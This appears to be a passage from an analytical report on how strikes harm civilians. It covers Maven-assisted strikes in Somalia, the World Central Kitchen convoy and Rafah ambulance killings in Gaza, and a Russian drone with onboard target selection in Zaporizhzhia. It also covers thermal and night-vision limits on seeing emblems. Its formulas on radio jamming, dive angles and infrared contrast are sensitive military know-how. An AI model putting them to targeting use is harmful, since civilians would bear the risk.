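The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could also be due to chance. The share rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about 9) to one in five of 153 (about 31). If the true share had stayed the same, a difference at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time. The counts also depend on local reports, which may have become more complete as Amnesty and journalists paid more attention to Somalia.

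Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is better supported. Maven may have prevented some mistakes while the looser rules caused more, but the Somali data do not support the claim that it made strikes safer. According to the investigation, the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and without that information nobody can isolate the software's effect.

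The article contains no response from the Pentagon. In the remarks that Bot Mutiny quotes, Palantir said Maven's "superior technology" was critical to deterring war and protecting civilians, but did not address the Somali figures. AFRICOM had disputed similar claims for years. In 2019 it said that al-Shabaab used old or doctored footage and coerced people into making false allegations, which is a reason to check each report. But AFRICOM's denials have not always been reliable. After a strike in spring 2018, recorded in Airwars (2018), AFRICOM denied for a year that any civilians had died, then admitted in April 2019 that some had. Horn Observer's *US military sheds some light on civilian casualties* describes a later AFRICOM review of 27 alleged incidents between February 2019 and March 2020, which closed 20 and left seven open.

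## Marked aid vehicles and ambulances struck at night in Gaza

On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones fired missiles at three cars belonging to World Central Kitchen, an American food charity, and killed all seven people in them. On 23 March 2025, Israeli soldiers in Rafah shot at ambulances, a fire engine and a UN vehicle, and killed 15 people. In both cases people decided to attack, and nothing published shows that a weapon selected the targets autonomously. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* mentions the charity's convoy in an argument about targeting algorithms, but does not claim that an algorithm chose it.

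The charity's cars had logos on their roofs, and the ambulances were driving with their emergency lights on. A controller may still attack such a vehicle because the sensor does not show its markings, because nobody has passed on whose vehicle it is, or because the controller knows whose it is and disregards that.

### A plan that stopped above the brigade

The fullest account of the convoy attack is DFAT's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024), which Air Chief Marshal Mark Binskin wrote for the Australian government. Binskin had no investigative powers, but he met the head of the Israeli military's inquiry and watched 90 minutes of unedited drone video without sound.

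The charity's deconfliction requests listed the vehicles, the staff (with photographs) and the planned route. An Israeli liaison office translated them and sent the approved details to Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for Gaza. Southern Command's order for the day dealt mainly with the jetty where the food would arrive by sea. The convoy's movements were in an annex that went out separately some hours later, and the inquiry found that these details never reached the brigade or the drone operator. The charity had also written that its staff would leave the lorries at a warehouse and travel on by car. Israeli officials quoted in the Oroville Mercury-Register (2024) said the soldiers watching the convoy had not read those messages.

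The lorries finished loading at about 8:30 pm and had to wait for permission to leave, so they travelled in the dark. On the way, a locally hired guard on top of one lorry fired a gun into the air. The brigade's fire support commander thought this looked like Hamas hijacking the convoy, and the brigade asked the liaison office about the armed men. The office could not reach the convoy directly, so its question went through the charity's headquarters in the United States to an employee at the warehouse. The employee answered by WhatsApp that the guards had "fake guns". The exchange seems to have continued after the missiles hit the cars.

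At the warehouse, 15 to 20 people moved around the parked escort cars for about ten minutes, and two to four of them had guns. The brigade asked permission to attack the cars. Higher command refused because the cars were too close to the aid convoy, and the division commander ordered no more strikes around humanitarian convoys that night.

### Four minutes on the coast road

As people got into the cars to leave, a drone operator thought one of the charity's drivers was putting a gun into a car. The military studied the video the next morning and concluded the operator had been mistaken. Michigan Public (2024) reports that the object was apparently a bag.

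The charity's three cars set off at 10:55 pm. The real gunmen left in a different car, which drove north. A second drone followed it to another warehouse, where up to four armed men got out, and the military let them go.

Missiles hit the charity's cars at 11:09, 11:11 and 11:13 pm. Two survivors from the first car moved to the second, and two from the second moved to the third, where everyone died. BBC's *Gaza aid convoy strike* used photographs and satellite images to place the second wreck 800 metres south of the first, and the third 1.6 kilometres farther on. If each car stopped where the missile hit it, the second car collected the survivors and drove 800 metres within two minutes. The drone crew had enough time to see people change cars, but there was hardly time for anyone to get an answer from the charity.

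The brigade fired at the second and third cars without identifying its target again, which the inquiry judged a violation of the military's procedures and rules of engagement. Binskin attributes one death to the mistaken identification and the disregard of the division commander's direction, and the other six deaths to this violation.

### Why a roof logo disappears at night

The inquiry also found that the drone operators could not see the roof logos in the dark. In BBC's *Israel-Gaza*, a journalist who watched part of the footage at a military briefing thought it appeared to confirm this. But that video was blurry. According to DFAT, editing and transmission had degraded the version shown at briefings, and the operators had a sharper picture. Bellingcat's *Strike That Killed World Central Kitchen Workers* (2024) judged that the markings were probably visible from above, depending on the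 camera. World Central Kitchen (2026) insists that the military had "full visual clarity" on the marked cars.

None of these accounts identifies the camera. The footage was black and white, which fits a thermal camera but also some low-light cameras. If the camera was thermal, the finding is physically plausible.

An ordinary camera records the wavelengths that the human eye sees, about 380 to 740 nanometres, according to a technology brief from RTI International. A logo stands out by day because its pigments reflect these wavelengths differently from the paint around it. A thermal camera records wavelengths more than ten times as long. At those wavelengths, the resin or plastic that holds the pigment largely determines how the surface radiates, so a blue logo and a white roof can both have an emissivity of around 0.9.

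The logo and the roof also become closer in temperature after dark. In sunshine, a dark logo absorbs more heat than a white roof and may be several degrees warmer, so a thermal camera can sometimes show it. But a sticker a tenth of a millimetre thick takes on the temperature of the metal beneath it within about a second, and a thin steel roof loses the extra warmth within minutes of sunset. A thick armoured roof takes longer, but the missiles hit these cars hours after dark.

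A slight difference in emissivity can still leave a trace, because a painted roof reflects a little of the cold sky, as bare metal does much more strongly for the SMArt 155's radiometer. If the logo and the roof have the same temperature T but their emissivities differ by Δε, they appear to differ in temperature by about

ΔT ≈ Δε (T⁴ − T_sky⁴) / 4εT³

where ε is their average emissivity and T_sky is the temperature of a surface that would radiate as much as the sky does.

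If a roof is at 290 K under a clear sky equivalent to 250 K, and the roof and logo have emissivities of 0.90 and 0.92, in either order, the logo appears about 0.7 degrees warmer or colder than the roof. Under cloud equivalent to 280 K, the difference is only 0.2 degrees.

A good thermal camera can measure both differences, but the operator may not see either. If the screen spreads 256 shades of grey over 40 degrees, from cool ground to a hot engine, each shade covers about 0.16 degrees. The logo then differs from the roof by four or five shades under a clear sky and by one under cloud. Differences that small are easy to miss on a moving car. Narrowing the temperature range might make the logo stand out, but the operator would need a reason to look for it.

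Low resolution is a less likely explanation for the missed logo. Seeing a rifle in someone's hands requires an image that shows objects a few centimetres wide, and a roof logo is much larger. Even so, rifles are hard to recognise from a drone. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc* reproduces a conversation in which an American sensor operator says you can only see one when its holder moves it, slings it over a shoulder or fires it. At the warehouse, a vague shape may have looked like a gun, while the logo that could have raised doubts did not show up in the image.

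### What the officers already knew

It is unclear how much a visible logo would have helped, because the brigade already knew the cars had come from an aid convoy. It had asked the liaison office about the convoy, and higher command had refused a strike because of the convoy. The brigade's staff then decided the situation had changed once the cars left the warehouse. The head of the inquiry told Binskin that the staff had misinterpreted the division commander's direction. The cars were also in a zone where any strike needed that commander's approval.

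The Israel Defense Forces' statement *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents* (2026) adds that personnel spent about half an hour trying to reach the charity to verify that the people in the cars were not its staff. The personnel must have considered that they might be. The brigade attacked after nobody confirmed it either way.

Nochi Mendel, the reserve colonel who ordered the strikes, told the Guardian that the aid workers became potential targets by mixing for a few minutes with armed guards whom the brigade assumed to be Hamas. "They were not innocent because they were connected to Hamas," he said in the newspaper's September 2026 investigation, which the Irish Examiner republished as *'Guilt by association'*. This practice, called *haflala*, or incrimination, gives field commanders wide discretion to designate people as militants, including by association. By that reasoning,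 a logo would have identified the aid workers but not protected them.

Mendel has an interest in presenting the strikes as normal practice, since the military dismissed him over them. But another officer familiar with the case guessed that 90% of qualified people would have reached the same decision. A senior officer from the military's own inquiry disagreed, arguing that the rules did not allow the brigade to incriminate 20 people because one of them was armed. The senior officer thought the mistaken identification could have justified the first missile but not the other two, because by then the brigade no longer knew whom it was striking.

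With the annex, the brigade could have matched the cars to the charity's list and would have known why they were leaving the lorries. DFAT concludes that the military did not knowingly attack the charity, and that officers who knew the plan saw the night's events quite differently from those who did not. The lost annex is therefore a strong explanation for the first missile, but a weaker one for the next two, which were fired after people without visible weapons had climbed out of a burning car.

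The military has changed its account of the route. In 2024 the head of the inquiry told Binskin that the military discovered the convoy's change of route only later, so it played no part in the attack. But the military's 2026 statement lists the cars' deviation from the agreed route among the reasons for suspicion. Binskin found that the decision to strike came before the cars turned south towards Rafah instead of returning to the charity's base, and soldiers who had not seen the plan could hardly have noticed a departure from it.

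The same statement suggests that notifications often fail to reach the soldiers who need them. It covers five incidents, and the military also describes gaps in coordination or information in three of the others. In November 2023, troops at a checkpoint did not know that a Médecins Sans Frontières convoy had received final approval. Soldiers who shelled the same charity's building in February 2024 lacked current information about it and could not see its sign from their side of the building. The third case involved an ambulance sent to rescue Hind Rajab, a five-year-old girl trapped in a car in Gaza City. Prosecutors selected these incidents, so they do not show how often coordination works.

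Armies also have a reason not to accept a logo as proof. In August 2025 an Israeli strike killed five people whom the military described as armed terrorists using a vehicle with World Central Kitchen's emblem. *Israel kills five armed terrorists posing as part of World Central Kitchen* (JNS, 2025) reports Israel's statement that the charity had confirmed the vehicle was not its own. An organization can settle whether a vehicle is its own if a controller can reach the organization in time.

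### The ambulances at Rafah

In Rafah the attackers were on the ground, much closer to the vehicles. Before dawn on 23 March 2025, soldiers in ambush in the Tel al-Sultan district fired at an ambulance they had identified as a Hamas vehicle. Munther Abed, a volunteer paramedic, told DW he lay on the floor in the back while the shots killed two colleagues in front. The soldiers also fired on more ambulances and a fire engine that came to help about an hour later, and on a UN vehicle roughly 15 minutes after that. The attacks killed eight Red Crescent workers, six members of Gaza's Civil Defence and one UN employee, according to Michigan Public (2025).

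The military first said the vehicles had been "advancing suspiciously" without headlights or emergency signals. It withdrew this account after a video emerged from the phone of one of the dead medics. *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab* (Frankel and Magdy, 2026) says the video shows the teams driving slowly with flashing lights and visible logos.

In April 2025 the military's inquiry blamed "poor night visibility" for a deputy commander's belief that the ambulances belonged to Hamas. Ynet's *IDF says Gaza paramedic deaths came from ambush targeting Hamas vehicle* reports that the officer said he had not identified their flashing lights. The inquiry also found a breach of orders. The military dismissed the officer for an "incomplete and inaccurate report", as quoted in the BBC's *'Operational misunderstanding' led to killing of Gaza medics, IDF inquiry says*.

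The IDF statement of August 2026 adds that the soldiers had received a report of five vehicles approaching at high speed, and that the vehicles then stopped very close to them and the people inside got out quickly. The speed is hard to reconcile with the video, but soldiers who hear such a report will probably expect an attack. The statement does not mention any warning that the vehicles were ambulances. If the report contained only their number and speed, it gave the soldiers no reason to wait before firing.

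### Flashing lights through night-vision equipment

The phone video shows that the lights were on, but it was filmed in visible light from inside the convoy. Soldiers using night-vision equipment may have seen something different, depending on the type of equipment.

Night-vision goggles usually amplify visible and near-infrared light and display it in a single colour, so an ambulance's red or blue lamps look much like headlights. Many goggles respond only weakly to blue light, so a blue lamp may appear fainter than it does to the naked eye. A bright lamp can also produce a halo that hides nearby markings, and some goggles dim the whole picture in response. But the flashing would normally still be very noticeable through goggles that amplify light.

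A thermal sight could miss the flashing. An LED lamp emits almost nothing at the wavelengths the sight detects, and the lamp's cover blocks most of what remains. An older bulb heats its cover, but glass and plastic warm and cool too slowly to follow several flashes a second, so the lamp looks like a steady warm patch. The red crescent on the door could also fail to show up in the thermal image, for the same reason as the roof logos.

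The public findings do not establish what the deputy commander was looking through, but distance is an unlikely excuse. The Washington Post's *IDF says 'misunderstanding' led to killings of Gaza emergency workers* reports that he opened fire on the second group from about 100 feet (30 metres). At that distance, an emblem half a metre wide looks nearly twice as wide as the full Moon, and anyone who lowered a thermal sight would have seen the lights.

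The length of the shooting also weakens the explanation, because even soldiers who misread the vehicles at first glance had minutes to notice the emergency lights. The research groups Forensic Architecture and Earshot analysed recordings from the scene and interviewed survivors. Felesteen's *مجزرة المسعفين في رفح*, an Arabic report on their findings, gives at least 910 recorded shots, 844 of them within five and a half minutes, or about five shots every two seconds. The investigators also concluded that the soldiers were on raised ground, from which the vehicles' lights and markings were clearly visible.

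Poor visibility at night might explain the first shots at the ambulances, but of all the attacks, it explains the one on the UN vehicle least well. Yoav Har-Even, the retired general who led the inquiry, said that by then the unit had realised it had killed unarmed paramedics, according to The Washington Post. The soldiers therefore knew that rescue vehicles were coming to that spot, yet the commander fired on another vehicle. The evidence points much more strongly to the commander disregarding what the unit knew than to poor visibility. The military attributed this shooting to operational errors in breach of regulations.

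The two investigations also disagree about what happened at close range. According to Common Dreams' *Investigation Details IDF's 'Execution-Style' Massacre of Gaza Medics* (2026), Forensic Architecture and Earshot found that soldiers fired at least eight shots at point-blank range, including one from one to four metres away. Fabian's *Admitting 'errors,' IDF fires officer over killing of 15 rescue workers* reports that the military's inquiry found no evidence of executions. If the close-range shots took place as described, a problem with night-vision equipment could not explain them.

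A Palestine Red Crescent spokeswoman quoted by TVC News called the military's report "invalid" because it shifted responsibility to one field commander's personal error. The UN also criticised the killings and helped recover the dead. Its staff first reached the site on 27 March and found the wrecked vehicles partly buried, but had to stop when the area became too dangerous. They returned with the Red Crescent three days later and uncovered a mass grave. The military acknowledges that its troops crushed the vehicles after the shooting. This made the lamps and markings harder to check.

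The military has also said that some of the dead belonged to armed groups, first giving the number as nine and then, in August 2026, as six. Even if some did, the military has not shown that the soldiers knew this when they fired, so it does little to explain why they failed to treat the vehicles as ambulances.

### Decisions and inquiries in 2026

On 19 August 2026 the military announced a criminal investigation into the Rafah killings. It found a reasonable suspicion of criminal misconduct in the shooting itself. Frankel and Magdy describe this case and the Hind Rajab case as the military's first criminal investigations into troop conduct in the Gaza war. After military police report to prosecutors, the military's top lawyer can continue the investigation or indict soldiers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

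The same announcement closed the World Central Kitchen case without a criminal investigation. The chief military prosecutor acknowledged "serious failures" in how the brigade had concluded that Hamas was in the cars, but found no reasonable suspicion of a crime given the series of suspicious signs. The IDF's *Conclusion of the Investigation Into the Incident* (2024) was harsher, calling all three strikes a serious violation of the military's commands and procedures. The 2026 announcement does not mention that violation, which bears most directly on the second and third missiles.

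Other countries have not accepted the decision as final. In its *MFA statement* (2026), Poland's Ministry of Foreign Affairs refers to a parallel investigation by Polish prosecutors. Australia's foreign minister promises to keep pressing Israel for justice in *Statement on Israel closing investigation on strikes against World Central Kitchen* (2026). In Britain, an inquest into the deaths of the three British victims is likely to examine the Israeli military's role, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Inquest into World Central Kitchen strike that killed British aid workers* (2026). Shehadi (2026) reports in *UK court could call Israeli military to give evidence* that the court might seek evidence from the military.

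The charity's founder, José Andrés, wants an independent investigation and the public release of all the video and audio. In *José Andrés' New Message on the IDF Strike*, Andrés (2026) says there were clear orders not to fire on the charity's staff. Outside experts could use the unedited video to check whether the roof logos appeared on the operators' screens. The audio matters at least as much because it could reveal whether anyone in the brigade said, before the first missile or between the later ones, that the cars might belong to an aid group.

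## The Russian drone attack in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026

On the evening of 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Russian operators had sent it towards the station, but Ukrainian investigators believe its onboard software was meant to choose the exact target, probably propane tanks. If they are right, this was an attack by an autonomous weapon, unlike the strikes at Barisha and in Gaza, where people chose the vehicles to attack.

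The findings became public that August in a New York Times investigation, which other outlets have summarised. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The Insider names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. On the night of the attack, the regional governor reported nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy, and damage to cars at the station (RBC-Ukraine, 2026). The governor said the drone had hit the station's grounds and did not mention the building, though the two accounts may still describe the same explosion.

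### What the wreckage contained

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence. The drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted radio signals. The drones carried video cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules inside them, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The data was unencrypted, so experts could view the terrain images that kept the drone on course and read the code that specified which classes of object it should attack. The Czech broadcaster ČT24 reports that these classes included fuel tanks and petrol stations.

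The missing antenna and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone by radio, but they do not establish that software chose the target. A drone that navigates by terrain images could dive at a point someone marked before launch. A person could also steer a drone through a fibre-optic cable without using radio, and Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that Russia was already testing a Molniya of that kind. The list of classes is the strongest evidence that software chose the target, since a drone that only flew to a marked point would not need such a list.

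All of this comes from officials and experts on one side of the war. They showed reporters two damaged drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins, but identifying the hardware does not establish what the software did. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article. Other drones in the attack failed to explode and stayed largely intact, and Tom's Hardware attributes the readable modules both to this attack and to intact test drones. The class list may therefore come partly from other drones of the same type. It would still be good evidence about the type, but only a log from the fatal drone could show which object that drone had selected.

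Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Earlier attacks of this kind may also have harmed civilians. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* states that Russia kept using an earlier autonomous drone, the V2U, "despite resulting civilian casualties", though the report's executive summary does not identify the casualties.

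### A civilian target and a failure in flight

The evidence does not suggest that the drone mistook a civilian vehicle for a military one. People sent it to a petrol station, and Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian strike on Ukrnafta petrol station in Dnipropetrovsk region kills two adults* (2026) reports that Russia destroyed 37 stations belonging to one Ukrainian company group in the first seven months of the year. A petrol station can become a military objective, for example by fuelling army lorries, but the accounts of the attack contain no evidence that this one had. If the drone's software had recognised the propane tanks perfectly, the drone would have hit them and might have killed more people.

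The immediate failure was in the flight path. To hit an object at a distance d behind a building of height h, a drone coming over the roof has to dive at an angle of at least θ, where

tan θ = h / d

To reach a tank 50 metres behind a 27-metre apartment block, a drone has to descend at an angle steeper than about 28 degrees, or it hits the building. A drone can use terrain images to work out its position, but those images may not show how tall the buildings are. It is unknown whether this caused the crash. A pilot watching the video might have seen the wall in time, but a pilot ordered to hit the station would still have endangered the same people.

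The case matters for ambulances and buses because Ukrainian evidence indicates that Russia has deployed a drone that selects targets by learned object class and that nobody can call back. The same drone could target vehicles if its makers trained it on a different list of classes. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* gives "military truck" and "person" as typical classes for such systems. A drone looking for military trucks above a city would fly over many delivery lorries, and if it selected one, its operators could not stop the attack.

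The drones used in the attack may also fall outside the draft definition before the UN expert group, which excludes weapons for which people determine the specific target. Russia could argue that its operators determined the target when they chose the station. That argument is somewhat persuasive for the station's tanks, which never move, but would be much less so for a stretch of road, where the vehicles constantly change.

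### Why jamming favours onboard targeting

A pilot who flies a drone by radio has to send it commands and receive its video. A jammer near the target can drown out the commands with noise. If both transmitters use similar antennas with a clear path to the drone, the ratio of the jammer's signal to the operator's is

J/S = (P_J / P_S) × (d_S / d_J)²

where P_J and P_S are the powers of the jammer and the operator's transmitter, and d_J and d_S are their distances from the drone. With the operator 40 kilometres away and the jammer one kilometre away, the second factor is 1,600, so a one-watt jammer is as strong at the drone as a 1,600-watt control station. Directional antennas, relays and rapid changes of frequency all help the operator. But the drone is usually closest to the jammer at the end of its flight, when steering matters most.

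The ground gets in the way as well. Over flat land, a radio link reaches about

d ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

with d in kilometres and the heights of the two antennas in metres. If the operator's antenna is 10 metres up and the drone is 40 kilometres away, the link fails once the drone drops below about 43 metres, even if nobody is jamming it. UNITED24 Media describes machine vision on the Molniya as a way to keep guiding the drone when the link drops at low altitude.

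Ukrainian pilots have also lost thousands of drones a month to Russian jamming, International Business Times reports. According to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine tests new kamikaze drones resistant to Russian jamming* (2025), the Ukrainian government's defence technology organisation, Brave1, finished testing strike drones in September 2025 that can withstand jamming and have a range of over 40 kilometres.

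Radio silence also helps the attacker avoid detection, because many drone detectors work by picking up transmissions. *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026) reported a warning three days before the attack from Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises Ukraine's defence minister. He said a drone detector "no longer saves you", a remark the Romanian outlet Digi24 also reported. Drivers and bus passengers who rely on detectors lose their warning too. Ukraine can still shoot these drones down. On 9 July, Euromaidan Press reported the first confirmed interception of an autonomous Molniya, by small interceptor drones.

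An army can deal with jamming without letting software choose the target. A pilot can control the drone through a fibre-optic cable instead of by radio, or select a vehicle before the radio link fails and leave only the final approach to software. An army has more reason to let drones search for targets on their own when no pilot can see the target before the link fails, or when it has more drones than pilots.

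### Following a chosen target or searching for a class

In a system that follows a target, the operator marks a vehicle on the screen. The software stores a small image of it, finds the best match in each new video frame, updates the stored image as the vehicle grows larger, and steers to keep the vehicle in the centre. It can do this without classifying the vehicle as a lorry or a tank. The drone could hit a bus if the operator selects it by mistake, or if the tracker switches to it when it passes in front of the real target. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, because a person selects the vehicle, but the operator cannot correct a mistake if the link fails after that.

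A system that searches for a class of object can attack something that fits its target profile without anyone having seen it first. Beskrestnov said in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) that the drones usually use YOLOv5, the detector that did far worse in the desert tests when the vehicles were half a kilometre further away. The Russian version was trained differently, so that result does not directly apply to it.

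Searching also puts many more vehicles at risk. An operator who marks one vehicle has to be right about that vehicle, whereas searching software has to be right about every vehicle it sees. Suppose that it mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for military trucks, that its errors are independent, and that it passes over 60 civilian vehicles. The chance that it finds at least one false target is

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%

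If it attacks the first match, it may never reach a real military truck.

Tom's Hardware reports that people in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, and that the city's defences include roughly 240 miles (390 kilometres) of netting. The sheeting should help against software that looks for the shape of a tank, but it would do nothing against a drone that dives at a marked point. A drone that fails to find a tank might also choose another target on its list.

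Trackers and systems that search for targets can use the same camera and computer, so advertising and even wreckage are hard to interpret. In October 2025, StateWatch's *“Molniya” with AI* (2025) dismissed the drone's supposed artificial intelligence as a relabelled video tracker. In February 2026, Lenta.ru (2026) reported that Beskrestnov had found a target-recognition computer on a Molniya that still had a radio modem, so an operator could have been involved. In May, Russia's defence ministry described the software as machine vision for tracking and pursuing targets, according to www1.ru's *The internal components of the "Molniya-2" drones, invulnerable to electronic warfare* (2026). A Russian operator told the same site that the drone could fly the last 500 metres by itself if it lost contact. Those descriptions fit a tracker at least as well as a system that searches. The drones from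 Zaporizhzhia differ because they could not receive an operator's choice of target by radio after launch.

Most Molniyas probably still have pilots. Beskrestnov told NV that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 of them a month, and described putting AI on all of them as a future possibility. Cost is unlikely to prevent this, since the cheapest version of the Jetson Orin sells for $249. Nvidia says the modules are not available in Russia and are not designed for military use, but that it cannot track them once they are sold.

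### The V2U

Russia appears to have tested this approach on the V2U, a loitering munition that it has used in combat since February 2025. Ukrainian military intelligence took one apart and found a Jetson Orin on a Chinese circuit board. The V2U navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, probably because Ukraine jams satellite navigation so effectively. According to CSIS, it lacks the components an operator would need to control it, selects targets independently and flies in groups that coordinate using visual markings. Beskrestnov believes that Russia used the V2U to train its neural network and then moved the same solution to the much cheaper Molniya, which is made of plywood and foam.

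CSIS says Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. The caution is justified because a drone's behaviour can be misleading. When the maker of another Russian drone, the Lancet, credited it with hitting fast Ukrainian sea drones, Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the flight path in the video looked more like a human pilot's. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, had earlier judged that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. The wreckage from Zaporizhzhia is strong evidence that some Russian drones no longer do.

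### Ukraine's own tests

Ukraine had tried a much less selective weapon two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes a 2024 test near Bakhmut in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, reportedly killing two Russian soldiers. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns the company that made them, told New Scientist that the drones sent back no video and had no other connection. AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* says the company has not repeated the trial. These accounts do not explain how anyone determined what killed the two soldiers.

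If the drones' software is set to attack everything, it hardly has to distinguish between vehicles, so an ambulance's safety depends entirely on where they fly. An ambulance collecting the wounded from that part of the front would have been a target.

More recently, Ukraine tested an autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, who was defence minister in June but had left office by August. Meduza reports no known deaths from those tests. The Russian drone was searching for a target similar to fuel storage, and software that recognises a fuel tank cannot distinguish an army's fuel from fuel for a town's buses.

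In other Ukrainian systems, a person orders the strike. Viktoria Kovalchuk, a spokeswoman for Brave1, told International Business Times that the operator of its AI-assisted drones locks onto the target and the software takes over from there. Censor.NET's *Ukrainian drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds* quotes Fedorov on an interceptor that automates 95% of the work of stopping a Shahed, a Russian long-range attack drone. Its operator still selects the target and gives the command to strike. These statements describe particular products, and the Crimean tests are evidence that Ukraine does not require a person to order the strike in every system it develops.

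Ukraine's Security Service combined the two in Operation Spiderweb, its drone attack on Russian airbases. A drone that lost its signal was to continue along a planned route under AI guidance and detonate its warhead once it reached and identified a designated target. People had chosen the airbases and targets beforehand, so the main risk was that something else might be there when the drone arrived.

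### Hits on cars, buses and ambulances

The accounts of the V2U and the autonomous Molniya include no case in which software selected an ambulance, bus or car as a target. The cars damaged on 6 July were at the petrol station, and nothing suggests that the drone was aiming at them.

Attacks on vehicles by piloted drones, however, are common. In July 2025 a Ukrainian serviceman said that Russian forces were hitting two or three Ukrainian vehicles a day on one highway near Pokrovsk, according to the Institute for the Study of War. On 5 July 2026, the day before the Zaporizhzhia attack, the Ukrainian site RegioNews (2026) ran a headline saying that Russian forces had deliberately hit a car carrying civilians in the Donetsk region. They used an FPV (first-person-view) drone, which sends its camera picture to the pilot's goggles, so the pilot would normally have seen the car. Such attacks are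 evidence of what pilots choose to hit, and counting them as recognition errors would overstate the software's errors and understate the pilots' responsibility.

A recognition error could easily go unnoticed. If a Molniya with both a radio modem and a recognition computer hits a bus, investigators may not be able to tell from the wreckage whether a pilot or the software chose the target. Beskrestnov found that the autonomous Molniya has a separate circuit that blows up the drone when someone opens its top cover, so investigators may not get to examine the computer either. Even the unit that launched the drone may never learn what it hit, because a drone without a communications link sends back no picture.

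## Making ambulances recognisable to weapons

A drone that searches for targets without a link to its operators, as the one at Zaporizhzhia apparently did, will avoid attacking an ambulance only if its own software recognises it. Lawyers, engineers and the Red Cross have looked for ways to make this possible through trials and proposals, none of which involved strikes. Most of the proposals are for autonomous weapons, but some would also check the decisions of people who approve strikes.

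### Signals the law already provides for

Annex I to Additional Protocol I lists ways for medical units and vehicles to identify themselves. States amended it in 1993, and the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Annex I to the Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions* (1996) contains the amended rules. Four articles matter most for an ambulance:

| Article | Signal | Rule for an ambulance |
|---|---|---|
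| 5 | Protective emblem | Visible from as far away as possible, especially from the air; may be lit at night or made of materials that technical instruments can detect |
| 7 | Flashing blue light | One or more, preferably at 60 to 100 flashes a minute |
| 8 | Radio message | In English, with call sign, position, number and type of vehicles, route and times |
| 9 | Electronic identification | A system for medical vehicles, if the warring parties agree on one |

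Each signal has limits. Unless the two sides agree otherwise, police cars and fire engines may also use blue lights. The radio message helps only if someone is listening on the right frequency. Article 9 also lets medical transports carry the transponders used by aircraft and ships, which answer a radar signal with a code. A system designed for road vehicles, however, needs a special agreement between enemies. Article 1 invites governments to agree on new signals at any time, so they could agree on a system for road vehicles before a war.

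Article 1 also provides that the signals do not create the right to protection. An enemy may not attack an ambulance just because its beacon has failed, and painting a cross on a tank does not protect it. The annex does not require weapons to have sensors that detect any of these signals, which is probably the biggest gap.

### Red crosses on infrared cameras

The original treaty text (ICRC, 1977) allowed emblems made of materials that technical instruments can detect. The amended Article 5 adds that the red part should be painted over black primer, to help infrared instruments in particular. Red and white paint both tend to reflect near-infrared light, so a red cross can fade into its white background in night-vision equipment. Black primer absorbs that light and makes the cross look dark, but it does little to make the cross visible to a thermal camera.

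*Visibility of the distinctive emblem on medical establishments, units, and transports* (Cauderay, 1990) describes trials that the ICRC ran with the Swiss Army in 1989 and 1990. On a dark, rainy night, observers looked at eight boards, each one metre across, with emblems in different paints and materials. Through image intensifiers, which amplify faint light, they could recognise most of the emblems at up to 200 metres. On a thermal camera, they could not see any of the emblems, even at 50 metres. Warming the boards with car headlights did not help. Engine heat also obscured the crosses on vehicles.

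Small emblems were also hard to see in daylight. Observers in an aircraft in good weather could not see the one-metre emblem on an ambulance at 1,000 metres, the shortest distance in that test. They could no longer recognise a five-metre flag at 3,000 metres. Flashing blue lights on a helicopter were recognisable at up to 10 kilometres at night but only about 1.5 kilometres by day.

The ICRC then tried adhesive tape that reflects heat radiation. A cross made of this tape mirrors the cold sky, as a bare metal roof does, while the white background mostly gives off its own heat. The temperature that each appears to have is

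T_app = [εT⁴ + (1 − ε)T_sky⁴]^¼

where T, ε and T_sky are the real temperature, the emissivity and the sky's equivalent temperature, as before. Suppose that the tape has an emissivity of 0.3, the background 0.9, and both are at 290 K. Under a clear sky equivalent to 250 K, the cross appears to be at 264 K and the background at 287 K, a difference of 23 degrees. Under cloud equivalent to 280 K, the difference shrinks to about 6 degrees. Both figures are far larger than the fraction of a degree that separates an ordinary logo from the roof around it.

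Trials supported this, with some limits. Loye (1997), in *Making the distinctive emblem visible to thermal imaging cameras*, reports that in November 1995 a Swiss army aircraft flew over four flags on a roof, with sides of 2, 3, 5 and 10 metres. Its thermal camera could detect the taped crosses by day and night, although dew made them fainter by covering the reflecting surface with a film of water. An earlier trial at sea, in March 1995, was less successful. Red crosses of 1.3 square metres on a lifeboat were hard to identify from a helicopter in rain and thick cloud, and results improved only slightly when the cloud lifted in the evening.

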